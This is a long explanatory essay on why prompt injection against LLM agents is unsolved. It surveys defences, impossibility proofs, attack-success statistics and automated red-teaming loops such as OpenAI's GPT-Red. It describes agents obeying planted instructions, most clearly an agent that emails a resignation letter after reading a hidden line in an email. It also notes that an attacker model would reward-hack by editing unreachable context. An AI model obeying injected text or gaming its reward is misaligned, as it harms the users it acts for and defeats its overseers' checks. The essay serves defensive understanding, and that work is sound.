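# Why prompt injection cannot yet be eliminated, and what large-scale testing and fast repair can achieve

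## What prompt injection is and what people disagree about

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that writes by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The attacker writes text for the model to read, worded so that the model does what the attacker wants instead of what the developer or user wants. The attacker doesn't need a stolen password or a bug in the surrounding code, only a way to get text to the model.

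The harm a prompt injection can cause depends on what the model can do. A chatbot without tools can at worst produce bad text. An agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by sending email, browsing or running code. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, describes a loop in which software acts on the model's output, then feeds the result back as part of the model's next input. Everything the agent fetches, whoever wrote it, goes into the same input as the user's request.

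In a direct prompt injection, the user types instructions meant to override those of the developer or operator, for example to make a company's chatbot print its confidential instructions. An indirect prompt injection is hidden or placed openly in third-party content that the agent reads while working for someone else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter did not write the line and may never see it.

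People often confuse both with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get content that the developer trained the model to refuse. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer, while in a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user. This distinction is clear for indirect injection but less so for direct injection, where the user is also the attacker. NIST classes jailbreaks and direct prompt injection as two kinds of "direct prompting attack". An earlier NIST edition put jailbreaks under prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Nobody in this dispute doubts that the user is a victim in indirect injection.

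In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main text model, abandoned a translation task because the passage contained an instruction to do something else. A day later, the programmer Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack "prompt injection" after SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a form field meant for data such as a name. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar solution in language models, but by April 2023 he had added that it looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on their current architecture.

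Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They wrote that researchers had until then assumed the attacker was the person prompting the model. They showed that Microsoft's Bing Chat, when it read the web page open in a user's browser, could pick up instructions that the user could not see. They also warned about assistants that both read and send email, because a malicious message could make the assistant send it on to other people. Less than three years later, OpenAI was offering an agent that could work in a user's inbox.

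### The resignation email

The clearest published example of an indirect injection comes from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). It targets the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, which views pages, clicks and types as the user would. The attack is a demonstration, found by a language model that OpenAI had trained to search for attacks on the agent.

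The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* describes an attack that begins with an email to the user. Below its signature, the email contains instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Nothing happens when the email arrives in the inbox, and anyone who knows the user's address could have sent it.

Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While doing this, the agent comes across the planted email and reads it, which is when untrusted text enters. An agent that helps with email has to read what strangers send, so reading it is not a mistake.

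The agent then treats the strange demand in the email as though it came from someone entitled to give orders, when it should treat the email as information. It writes the letter and sends it to the chief executive, and it never writes the out-of-office reply.

Even then, a system-level safeguard could have stopped the resignation letter from reaching the chief executive. These safeguards sit outside the model and include permission limits, filters and confirmation steps. If the agent had been allowed to save drafts but not send new messages, it could not have sent the letter. A filter might have removed the malicious email before the agent opened it. A confirmation step would have shown the user the letter and asked whether to send it. OpenAI says it designs its agents to ask before some consequential actions, including sending email, but does not say whether that step was active in the demonstration.

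A confirmation step would also easily catch a resignation, because almost anyone would notice it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tested a less noticeable attack, in which the injected text gets an email assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Few products would ask permission to mark an email as read, and few users would read the request carefully if they did.

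OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent and strengthened the safeguards around it. The Decoder reports that after the update, the agent detects this injection and asks the user how to proceed.

### How developers train and test against it

Much of the training aims to teach models whose words count. An instruction hierarchy is a trained ranking in which the developer's instructions win over the user's, and the user's over content fetched by tools. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, put one more level on top, the system message from the company that provides the model, and they state the rule exactly. Begin with $B_0$, the set of all possible responses, and go down the ranks. If $C_i$ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank $i$, then

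$$B_i = B_{i-1} \cap C_i$$

unless that intersection is empty, in which case $B_i = B_{i-1}$ and the instructions at that rank drop out. Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for the PIN. No response satisfies both, so the user's request drops out and the model should refuse.

This rule fits the resignation email less well than the PIN. An agent could write an out-of-office reply and also resign without contradiction, so the rule, read literally, would not block the email's instruction. It protects the user only if the model takes the request to include an unstated limit (do this, and nothing drastic besides) or if a higher-ranked message states the limit. Models have to learn to read requests this way from examples, and they may fail on cases unlike those examples.

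Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find weaknesses. People do it, sometimes in public contests for prize money, but their exercises take a long time to design and run, and produce too few attacks to train a model on. Language models now do it too. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model of the same name, built by OpenAI, that sends a prompt, observes the response and revises the prompt, roughly as human testers do.

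In adversarial training, the developer trains the model on the discovered attacks and rewards it for ignoring them and finishing the user's task. Rewarding task completion matters because an agent could otherwise stay safe by refusing to open email, which would make it useless. In *GPT-Red*, the technical paper on the same system, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) write that the main weakness of earlier efforts was training on a small collection of attacks, because a model can learn the patterns in that collection and remain vulnerable to other attacks. Developers usually check for this with a held-out test, which uses attacks, tasks or whole domains that they kept out of training.

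Test results also depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries. A static attack is a fixed text, written without regard to the defence being tested. An adaptive attack changes in response to how the defended system behaves, within a query budget, which is the number of tries the attacker gets. Nasr and colleagues ran both against two defences that use prompts to keep a model's attention on the user's task. One marks off the trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. Static attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against each defence. A low success rate for static attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence is safe, though a high rate is still a sign that it is vulnerable.

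"Attack success rate" can refer to at least two measures. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by attempts. Wallace and colleagues in one experiment count the share of test cases in which at least one attack works, but elsewhere in the same paper they average over attempts. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker with 200 tries would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but the example shows how a model can look nearly immune by the first measure and highly vulnerable by the second. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, while The Decoder reported that targeted attacks succeeded against it more than three times in ten. The two tests used different attacks and rules, so these figures do not contradict each other.

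### Three claims that need different evidence

"Prompt injection is unsolved" can mean that every current model can be injected, that no present defence guarantees protection, or that no future defence ever will. Headlines conflate these claims, though evidence for one gives little support to the next.

Testing has clearly shown that current models can be injected. In the contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models from 2025. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. The task was easier than in real life because attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, but it was also harder because in nearly every scenario the agent's final reply had to hide what had happened. Neither condition matters much here, since one working attack is enough to show that a model can be injected. OpenAI's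 GPT-5.6, from mid-2026, does far better, with GPT-Red succeeding in under 4% of its attempts at indirect injection. Even so, Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". If testers someday found no working attack on a model, that would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that the model can't be injected, because someone else might search better.

A guarantee against prompt injection would hold whatever the attacker writes, as the separation of commands from data does for a database. No defence that leaves an agent with its full powers offers one. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences, most of them with attack success rates above 90%, although the majority had first reported rates near zero. OpenAI concedes that the nature of the attack makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging". In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*,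 Poireault (2026) reported in June that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organisation that ranks software security risks, still called it an "unresolved problem". Limiting an agent's powers can provide a guarantee, because an agent with no means of sending email cannot email a resignation, whatever its model does.

The claim about all future defences is a forecast, and its best-known supporters hedge it. David C, who argues that language models make no inherent distinction between data and instructions, writes that such attacks "may never be totally mitigated". OpenAI says "unlikely", and Willison's doubt was about the current architecture. Even a long record of broken defences cannot show that every future defence will fail, because that conclusion needs an argument about how the models work.

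Even if the forecast is true, it doesn't settle whether to use agents. The Decoder thinks it nearly does, because letting agents near bank accounts or confidential documents is hard to justify until someone fixes the flaw at its root. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which people live with even though they also persist. The Decoder calls that comparison misleading, because scams exploit human inattention while this weakness lies in the technology, and the company that built the technology should fix it. The Decoder seems right about who is responsible, but its argument leaves open how often attacks would succeed against a well-maintained agent and how much damage each would do, and a decision about banking needs both numbers.

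### Repair the agent or restrict it

Most of the practical disagreement is over what to do when no defence is guaranteed to stop every injection. OpenAI repeatedly attacks its agent and trains it on the attacks that succeed, a cycle it calls a rapid response loop, to make successful injections rare and difficult to carry out. David C and Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security firm Aikido, instead assume that some injections will succeed and want to limit what the agent can do when that happens. Eriksen told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, that red teaming catches obvious failures without changing "the underlying dynamic", and he wanted much clearer boundaries on what these systems may do.

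The two camps share many tools. OpenAI offers confirmation steps and a mode in which the agent browses without the user's logins, and David C also recommends techniques that make injection harder. They disagree about whether to rely mainly on restrictions or on repair. Restrictions make an agent less useful, since an agent barred from sending email so that it cannot resign on a user's behalf also cannot answer that user's mail. Repair keeps the agent useful, but an injection that gets through can do whatever the agent can.

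Which drawback is worth accepting depends on three questions of fact. The first is whether the supply of working attacks runs out. If each round of repair leaves fewer attacks to find, attacks will eventually take more effort than they are worth, but if rewording always produces another one that works, the rounds never end. The second is whether a repair stops attacks it was not trained on, or only those the developer already had and close variants of them. The third is whether repairs arrive before attackers strike. OpenAI expects its repairs to arrive first because its automated attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot do. However, an outsider needs only one attack that OpenAI has not yet found.

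## The view that language models cannot be made fully immune

The case for restricting agents depends on a claim about how language models work. David C makes that claim by comparing them with databases, where engineers found a reliable fix for SQL injection.

That fix, the parameterised query, defines the command first and leaves a blank for the visitor's text. The database treats whatever fills the blank only as a value to look up. If a visitor types a valid command into a box meant for a customer's name, the database searches for a customer whose name matches that text.

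A language model has no such blank. In the recruiter's system, the software joins the request to score a CV and the CV into one text, and the model predicts the next token from all of it. The applicant's hidden line and the recruiter's request affect that prediction in the same way, by making some continuations more likely than others. A developer can put markers around the CV, or train the model to give the recruiter's words more weight, but David C regards both as attempts to "overlay" a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make it.

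*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference to grammar. A database language has strict rules that let software tell a command from a value, but English has no such rules. For example, "Please invite her to interview" is an order when the recruiter types it and an opinion when it appears in a referee's letter.

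David C thinks an older idea, the confused deputy, fits prompt injection better than SQL injection does. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using powers they lack themselves. An applicant can't put a candidate forward for interview, but the CV system can, and the applicant uses the hidden line to make it do so. Programmers can repair an ordinary deputy by making it check what each requester is allowed to do. A language model would have to work out whose request it is handling from text that the attacker partly wrote. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit the damage a confused one can do.

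Lists of forbidden phrases don't help much, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways and the model will still understand most of them. Trained detectors have a related weakness. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) ran two of Meta's detectors on 8,400 business emails, half of which falsely claimed that the user had authorised the assistant to act. None of the emails used the stock phrases of prompt injection. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

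### How far the argument goes

The missing boundary explains why no developer can promise that a model will ignore every injection, but it can't be used to predict how often injections will work. Narisetty and colleagues likewise argue that "no guarantee" is a claim about structure and doesn't mean that defences inside the model always fail. They cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred. Knowing that a model predicts tokens isn't enough to work out these rates, or to tell whether the next model's will be half as high.

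The claim that models make no distinction between instructions and data is also too strong if it refers to their internal processing. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activations whether a token belonged to an instruction or to data. With ordinary models, the classifiers became reliable after several layers of processing. These models therefore contain the information, but nothing forces the rest of the computation to treat the two differently.

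David C mostly hedges his forecast that the problem will last, with phrases such as "very possible" and "a good chance". But in the passage on confused deputies he says the risk "can't be mitigated", and he gives no further argument for the stronger wording. To extend that claim from today's models to all future ones, he would need a proof, which several groups have tried to supply, or at least a premise about what future models must be like.

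### Proofs about filters

In *Position*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) studied filters that judge a model's output by its meaning. If a user has the model write a forbidden answer in cipher, the answer is just as harmful once decoded. Any harmless-looking output might be a forbidden one in some cipher, so a filter that doesn't know which ciphers the user can read has to allow everything or nothing.

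The proof applies only if the model can carry out any such transformation and the recipient can reverse it. A malicious chatbot user may well be able to do so. In the resignation email example, however, the chief executive had to be able to read the letter, so a filter could have read it too. The result matters more for injections that send private data to the attacker, who can decode it. Glukhov and colleagues say their impossibility proof doesn't cover input filters.

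Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that nobody can open without doing a set amount of computing. Only the model runs long enough to open them. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, as most cryptographers believe, and that the filter can't inspect the model's weights. It also concerns jailbreaks rather than prompt injection, and applies to models constructed for the proof. Still, companies usually put a small, fast filter in front of a large model, and the theorem means that this arrangement can't come with a general guarantee.

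*The Defense Trilemma*, by Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), addresses prompt injection by name. Let $X$ be the space of prompts and $f(x)$ a score for how badly the model behaves on prompt $x$, with $x$ counting as safe when $f(x) < \tau$. A filter is a function $D$ that rewrites prompts before the model sees them. Bhatt and colleagues proved that no $D$ can have all three of these properties:

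- it is continuous, so that similar prompts get similar rewrites
- it leaves safe prompts alone, so that $D(x) = x$ whenever $f(x) < \tau$
- it makes everything safe, so that $f(D(x)) < \tau$ for every $x$

If the space of prompts has no gaps and contains both safe and unsafe ones, some prompt $z$ lies exactly on the threshold, with safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. The filter doesn't change those safe prompts. By continuity it can't change $z$ either, so $f(D(z)) = \tau$, which isn't safe.

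Lean, a proof-checking program, has verified the argument, so the doubts are about how much it covers. It guarantees only one failure, a prompt exactly on the threshold. Proving that a whole region of prompts is unsafe requires further assumptions about how steeply $f$ rises. The argument also applies only to continuous filters, and many real filters aren't continuous. A classifier that deletes everything above a cut-off score can delete one of two nearly identical emails and keep the other, and Bhatt and colleagues explicitly exclude such classifiers. Their second version, which covers finite sets of prompts, shows that a filter that makes every prompt safe must turn some different inputs into the same output. This is hardly a drawback, because a filter could do so by replacing every malicious email with the same blank notice, and the user would lose nothing of value.

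### Proofs about models

The earliest of these results about the model itself concerns misbehaviour in general. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model's probability distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

Training makes $\alpha$ small. But each sentence that the bad part would be likelier to write shifts weight towards the bad part, so a long enough run of such sentences brings it out. The number of sentences needed is at most

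$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

where $\beta$ measures how sharply a sentence tells the two parts apart and $\epsilon$ is how close to fully bad the attacker wants to get. The logarithm is bad news for defenders. Wolf and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at between 5 and 20 for Meta's Llama models. At those values, training that makes the bad part a thousand times rarer lengthens the prompt by somewhere between a third of a sentence and one and a half sentences. A system prompt that tells the model to behave well also only lengthens the attack.

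The argument depends on the model being such a mixture, with a bad part that stays bad whatever the prompt. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract that part from a real model, so their experiments used a separately trained model instead. If training brought $\alpha$ to exactly zero, the theorem would no longer apply, but no amount of testing could confirm that $\alpha$ was zero.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) comes closest to proving David C's claim. Its standard is that two pieces of untrusted text with the same meaning must always lead to the same decisions about tools, refusals and memory, however the attacker encodes them. The paper argues in three steps that no ordinary model can guarantee this.

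The first concerns origin. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the best possible guess from those numbers about whether the token came from a trusted source is wrong with probability

$$P_e^\star = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

if both sources are equally common. TV is 1 when trusted and untrusted text never produce the same numbers, and 0 when they produce them equally often. The word "send" starts out with the same numbers in the user's request and in a stranger's email, so TV is below 1 and some error is unavoidable. Next, the model's attention mechanism, through which each token draws on the others, carries untrusted text into the computation that chooses the action. Finally, training covers a finite number of wordings and the attacker has infinitely many.

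In the first step, Pant and colleagues assume rather than prove the overlap deeper in the network, where a token's numbers also depend on its context. The classifiers that Zverev and colleagues trained suggest that the overlap may be slight, although a finite test can't show that it is zero. The last step shows that training can't certify a model as immune, but not that every trained model is vulnerable. Pant and colleagues exempt models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, models whose structure blocks attention from one to the other, and systems where an outside program decides which tools may run. Their theorem therefore supports David C's view of the models people use now but leaves open whether other designs could be immune.

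### Proofs about decisions and whole systems

Some injections contain no instruction. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. Whether the agent should pay depends on whether that is true. Suppose the agent sees the same information whether the approval is real or an attacker made it up. It then pays with the same probability $p$ in both cases, so it wrongly pays the attacker with probability $p$ and wrongly refuses the honest claimant with probability $1-p$. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

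This proof doesn't depend on tokens or neural networks, so it holds equally for a perfect model, a rule book or a clerk. But it applies only where such identical pairs exist, and a phone call to the department head would tell the two cases apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian predict, but don't claim to have proved, that these pairs will become more common as agents work with less supervision.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a positive result for whole systems. It compares an agent with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the twin wouldn't also reveal. A computer-checked proof shows that an agent meets this standard if, by the time it first reads untrusted text, a trusted program has permanently removed every tool an injection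 could use. The result holds whichever injected instructions the model obeys, provided that each triggers a single action and that the timing of the model's obedience doesn't depend on the secrets. The proof allows the attacker to see the agent's messages but not their exact timing.

This protection prevents an agent from reading an email and then replying to it. The proof also requires a plan fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted, so it doesn't apply to agents whose model chooses each action as it goes. And it covers only leaks, so it doesn't cover the resignation letter, which revealed nothing to the attacker.

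### Building the boundary into the model

The opposing view is that only today's designs have this limit. SQL injection was common for years before better defaults made it rare, and Pant and colleagues note that buffer overflows, in which an attacker's data spills into memory and runs as code, took about three decades to contain. If engineers can build language models that separate instructions from data, the term "inherently confusable" will apply only to earlier models.

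The first defences relied mostly on training. StruQ marks the instruction and the data as separate sections and trains the model to ignore instructions in the data section. SecAlign gives the model pairs of answers, one that follows the user and one that follows an injection, and trains it to prefer the first. Meta-SecAlign adds a new role for untrusted data to the conversation format, as *Know Thy Enemy* (2026) explains. StruQ and SecAlign reported attack success near zero, but Narisetty and colleagues cite later adaptive tests in which attacks succeeded in nearly every case against StruQ on one benchmark and in 88% of cases against SecAlign. Nasr and colleagues also broke Meta-SecAlign, one of the twelve defences they tested.

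This training can also make a model worse at judging what the user has allowed. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant whose user wanted only a summary, using emails that falsely claimed the assistant had permission to reply. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, sent a reply 54% of the time, and its SecAlign version 88% of the time. Neither version sent anything in response to more conventional injections. But when the user asked for a warning about suspicious emails, the original flagged 90% of the injections and the SecAlign version only 55%.

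Zverev and colleagues changed the model's design instead. Their method, ASIDE, rotates the numbers that represent each data token by 90 degrees, so that "send" in an email enters the model as something different from "send" in a request. This addresses the overlap in the first step of the argument by Pant and colleagues. Averaged over six small models, ASIDE cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on another. A model can therefore still follow instructions in text that is clearly marked as data. An earlier method called ISE, which shifts the numbers instead of rotating them, made almost no difference on average.

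*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most promising results so far. A model's attention is made up of many units called heads, which do different jobs. Shilov and colleagues trained a small set of gates that control how much each head attends to untrusted text. A head that helps carry out instructions can then give little attention to a web page while other heads still extract information from it.

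They tested the gates against an attacker model trained by trial and error to write injections. Against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the strongest attacker succeeded in 97% of test cases with no added defence, 85% with SecAlign and 10% with the gates. Against Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 99%, 82% and 1%. The gated models did about as well as the originals on ordinary tasks, whereas GPT-OSS-20B with ASIDE completed only 10% of the tasks in a standard test of agents.

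The low rates may slightly overstate how well the gates work. The attacker trained directly against them succeeded so rarely during training that it had little to learn from, and an attacker trained against SecAlign did better. Shilov and colleagues' attack with full access to the model's internals also passed 50% success against the gated model, though it needed about three times as much computing. The gates reduce attention to untrusted text but never shut it off completely, so they don't provide the hard block that Pant and colleagues exempt.

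A hard block might give a guarantee, but an agent booking a flight has to let the prices on a web page affect which flight it books. The results with gates make it plausible that better designs will bring attack success rates far below today's. They give much less reason to expect a useful agent that no text can mislead, because an email can still contain a false claim about who approved a refund.

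### People fall for tricks too

A common reply is that complete immunity is the wrong standard, since companies let their staff read email and pay invoices even though fraudsters sometimes fool them. The refund example supports this reply. A clerk with the same information as the agent would face the same choice between paying a fraudster and refusing an honest claim, so requiring complete immunity would rule out the clerk as well as the agent.

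The comparison with people understates how vulnerable agents are in two ways, though. People mostly fall for false claims, while agents can also be made to obey a stranger's instructions. Very few secretaries would resign on their employer's behalf because an email from a stranger told them to. Tricks also transfer more readily between agents than between people. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a model write and revise emails until they got an assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send unauthorised replies. They then gave the best of these emails, unchanged, to assistants running on other companies' models. The emails worked 63% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 93% on Gemini 3 Pro. The assistants had instructions not to check with the user first, so a product that asks before sending should do better. Even so, a fraudster who fools one clerk can't be as confident of fooling a clerk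 at another company, and can't practise on an exact copy of that clerk beforehand.

Employers also have safeguards in case their staff are fooled. They cap what one person can pay out, ask for a second signature on large sums, and have someone phone the supplier when its bank details change.

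## The view that constant attack and repair can make injections rare

Employers who limit how much one person can pay out also train their staff to recognize the latest frauds, and update the training when a new one appears. OpenAI and Google want to train agents the same way, but faster, and to invent many of the attacks themselves before anyone else does.

OpenAI expects prompt injection to persist, as scams do, and Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, calls it "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) describes the aim as making attacks "much harder, costlier, and more complex". Both companies therefore accept David C's main point, that no model comes with a guarantee, but they think a developer can make a lot of progress without one.

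Email is probably the best precedent. Nobody has solved phishing, and no spam filter is proven to catch everything, yet people use email for nearly all their business. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) reports that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware.

The attacker's accounts show why rarity might be enough. Suppose an attacker spends $F$ on finding an injection that works, then sends it to $N$ users before the developer blocks it. Each copy costs $c$ to send and succeeds with probability $p$, and each success is worth $V$. The expected profit is

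$$N(pV - c) - F$$

Training the agent lowers $p$ and raises $F$, and quick repair lowers $N$. The attacker's profit can turn negative while $p$ is still well above zero. For example, if an injection earns 50 dollars each time it works, works on one agent in a hundred and costs almost nothing to send, ten thousand emails bring in about 5,000 dollars. An attacker who spent 20,000 dollars finding that injection would lose money.

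The argument is much weaker for valuable targets. If a finance director's agent can move a million dollars, an email with a 1% chance of success is worth 10,000 dollars to the attacker on average, so three emails cover the cost of the same search. Raising attackers' costs therefore protects ordinary users from mass attacks more than it protects the few users worth targeting individually.

### OpenAI's loop, step by step

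The loop that OpenAI described in December 2025 starts with the attacker model that found the resignation email. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The method suits tasks where rewards come late and rarely, as they do here, because an injection may have to steer a browser agent through a long series of clicks before the agent sends an email or transfers money. Most earlier automated red teaming had produced smaller failures, such as a model printing a particular phrase or making one wrong tool call. OpenAI reports that its attacker could steer the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it used some strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports.

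Before submitting an attack, the attacker can pause its reasoning to send a draft to a simulator. The simulator runs through how the browser agent would respond to the text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tests it again, repeating this several times.

Once a new class of attack works, OpenAI trains an updated agent against the attacker, giving priority to the attacks that the current agent fails to resist. Its engineers also use the record of each attack to look for weaknesses in the monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's context, and system-level safeguards. When OpenAI sees real adversaries using a technique, it can imitate the technique in the same process and change its defences across the platform.

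The December 2025 update, which gave all Atlas users the retrained agent, was one round of this loop. The announcement is weak evidence that the loop works. It demonstrates one attack, but gives no attack success rate before or after the update and no dates that would show how long the repair took. OpenAI itself claimed only "early promise".

### Quick repairs and slow ones

How fast a repair reaches users depends on which part of the system it changes. The quickest repairs Gavish describes are configuration changes. Google's central policy engine holds the rules for which tools an agent may use in sequence, which links to strip out and when to ask the user, so engineers can tighten a rule without retraining anything. In an emergency, they can block a particular pattern of text outright. OpenAI uses AI monitors to detect and block injections, and according to its *Understanding prompt injections*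 (2025), it can update them rapidly when it discovers a new attack. Rewriting the safety instructions in the model's context needs no training either.

Classifiers, the small models that screen incoming text, take longer to update because someone has to collect or generate examples of the new attack and retrain on them. The agent's own model usually takes longest. OpenAI did update Atlas with a retrained model, but it used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, the next major model, so users had to wait for that release to benefit.

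The quickest repairs tend to be the narrowest. Blocking a pattern stops one wording, and the attacker can pick another, whereas retraining might cover the whole family of attacks. A quick fix mostly helps until retraining is done, and against some attacks it doesn't even do that. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) acknowledges that filters on incoming text usually miss the most developed injections, which read like ordinary messages from a colleague. To catch one, a filter has to detect a lie, often without the facts needed to check it.

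Even so, figures published by Anthropic show that the safeguards around a model can greatly reduce successful attacks. Anthropic tested its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, with an adaptive attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 tries in each environment. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 13.8% of attacks succeeded without safeguards, 10.8% with the extension's original safeguards, and 1.9% with improved ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, a more resistant model, the rates were 8.0%, 7.6% and 1.4%. Improving Sonnet's safeguards therefore helped much more than switching to Opus under the original safeguards, which lowered the rate from 10.8% to 7.6%. Anthropic improved the classifiers that scan untrusted content and the way the system steers the model after they flag a possible attack.

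That supports the hope that agents can be repaired between model releases. But the attacker used techniques that Anthropic already knew about, and updated classifiers should do best against those.

### What the developer has that outsiders lack

OpenAI's hope of finding attacks first depends partly on access to the target's private reasoning. An outsider whose injection fails often learns only that it failed. OpenAI's attacker can read the reasoning to see why. The agent may have noticed that the sender wasn't the user, or it may have skimmed past the passage, and these call for different revisions. Wallace and colleagues explain that GPT-Red often also received the probability of each token in the defender's response, which lets an attacker tell that one failed draft came closer than another.

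OpenAI also knows its own defences, which outsiders have to work out from the agent's behaviour, and it has far more computing power than most outsiders. Training GPT-Red took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI also runs the platform, so its monitors can sometimes catch people developing injections there before they use them on anyone.

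Some of this lead may shrink as public models improve. OpenAI builds its attackers from frontier models because better models make better attackers, but outsiders can also rent or download strong models. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write injections without any special training as an attacker. Given a single attempt, it did about as well as human red-teamers, and it did considerably better once it could practise on the target. An outsider with an ordinary account can practise too, though without seeing the target's private reasoning and at some risk of detection.

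### How OpenAI trains GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, extends the approach from one browser agent to many kinds of agent. It uses self-play, in which the attacker and the defenders train at the same time, each on the other's latest efforts.

A round begins with a task from OpenAI's normal training, such as researching a question on the web or fixing code. When the defender reads something from outside, OpenAI interrupts it and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data or delete a directory. GPT-Red can write in only one place, which may be the body of an email, a region of a web page, the output of a tool or a few unimportant files. It can usually see the user's latest message, and it can test drafts on the defender a limited number of times before submitting a final version.

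Programs and judge models then check whether a real outsider could have carried out the attack. If not, the attack is invalid and GPT-Red gets no reward. Without that check, GPT-Red would soon learn to cheat by editing parts of the conversation that no outsider could reach. If the attack is valid, the defender continues with the planted text in its context. GPT-Red gets a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender gets one if it resists the attack and completes the user's task.

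Building attack tests on ordinary tasks also eases the old shortage of scenarios, because whenever OpenAI trains its agents for a new kind of work, it gets new scenarios for testing attacks on them.

In a smaller trial run, Wallace and colleagues found that the attacker's success rate rose, fell when the defender learned to resist the current trick, and rose again when the attacker found another. They also compared defenders trained against a fixed attacker model, the same model with the chance to practise, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. Training the two together produced the defender that best resisted direct injections in held-out tests. The comparison used a smaller model and didn't cover indirect injection, so it is better evidence for this training design than for any particular figure for products.

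In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker settled on a narrow class of attacks that worked, and a defender trained on those would have learned little about resisting others. OpenAI therefore used many defenders, including models that resist different kinds of attack. No single technique beats them all, so the attacker has to find each one's weakness. Wallace and colleagues tested this by training an early version of the attacker against nine fixed defenders, then replaying the attacks it had found for each one against the other eight. Many failed, a sign that the attacker had tailored them to specific defenders.

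OpenAI expects more robust models to train better attackers, which will then train more robust models. That isn't guaranteed, because an attacker that almost never succeeds has almost nothing to learn from, as Shilov and colleagues found when they trained one against their attention gates. Keeping older and weaker models among the defenders may help by giving the attacker models it can beat, but that would not by itself teach it how to beat the newest one.

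### How well GPT-Red attacks

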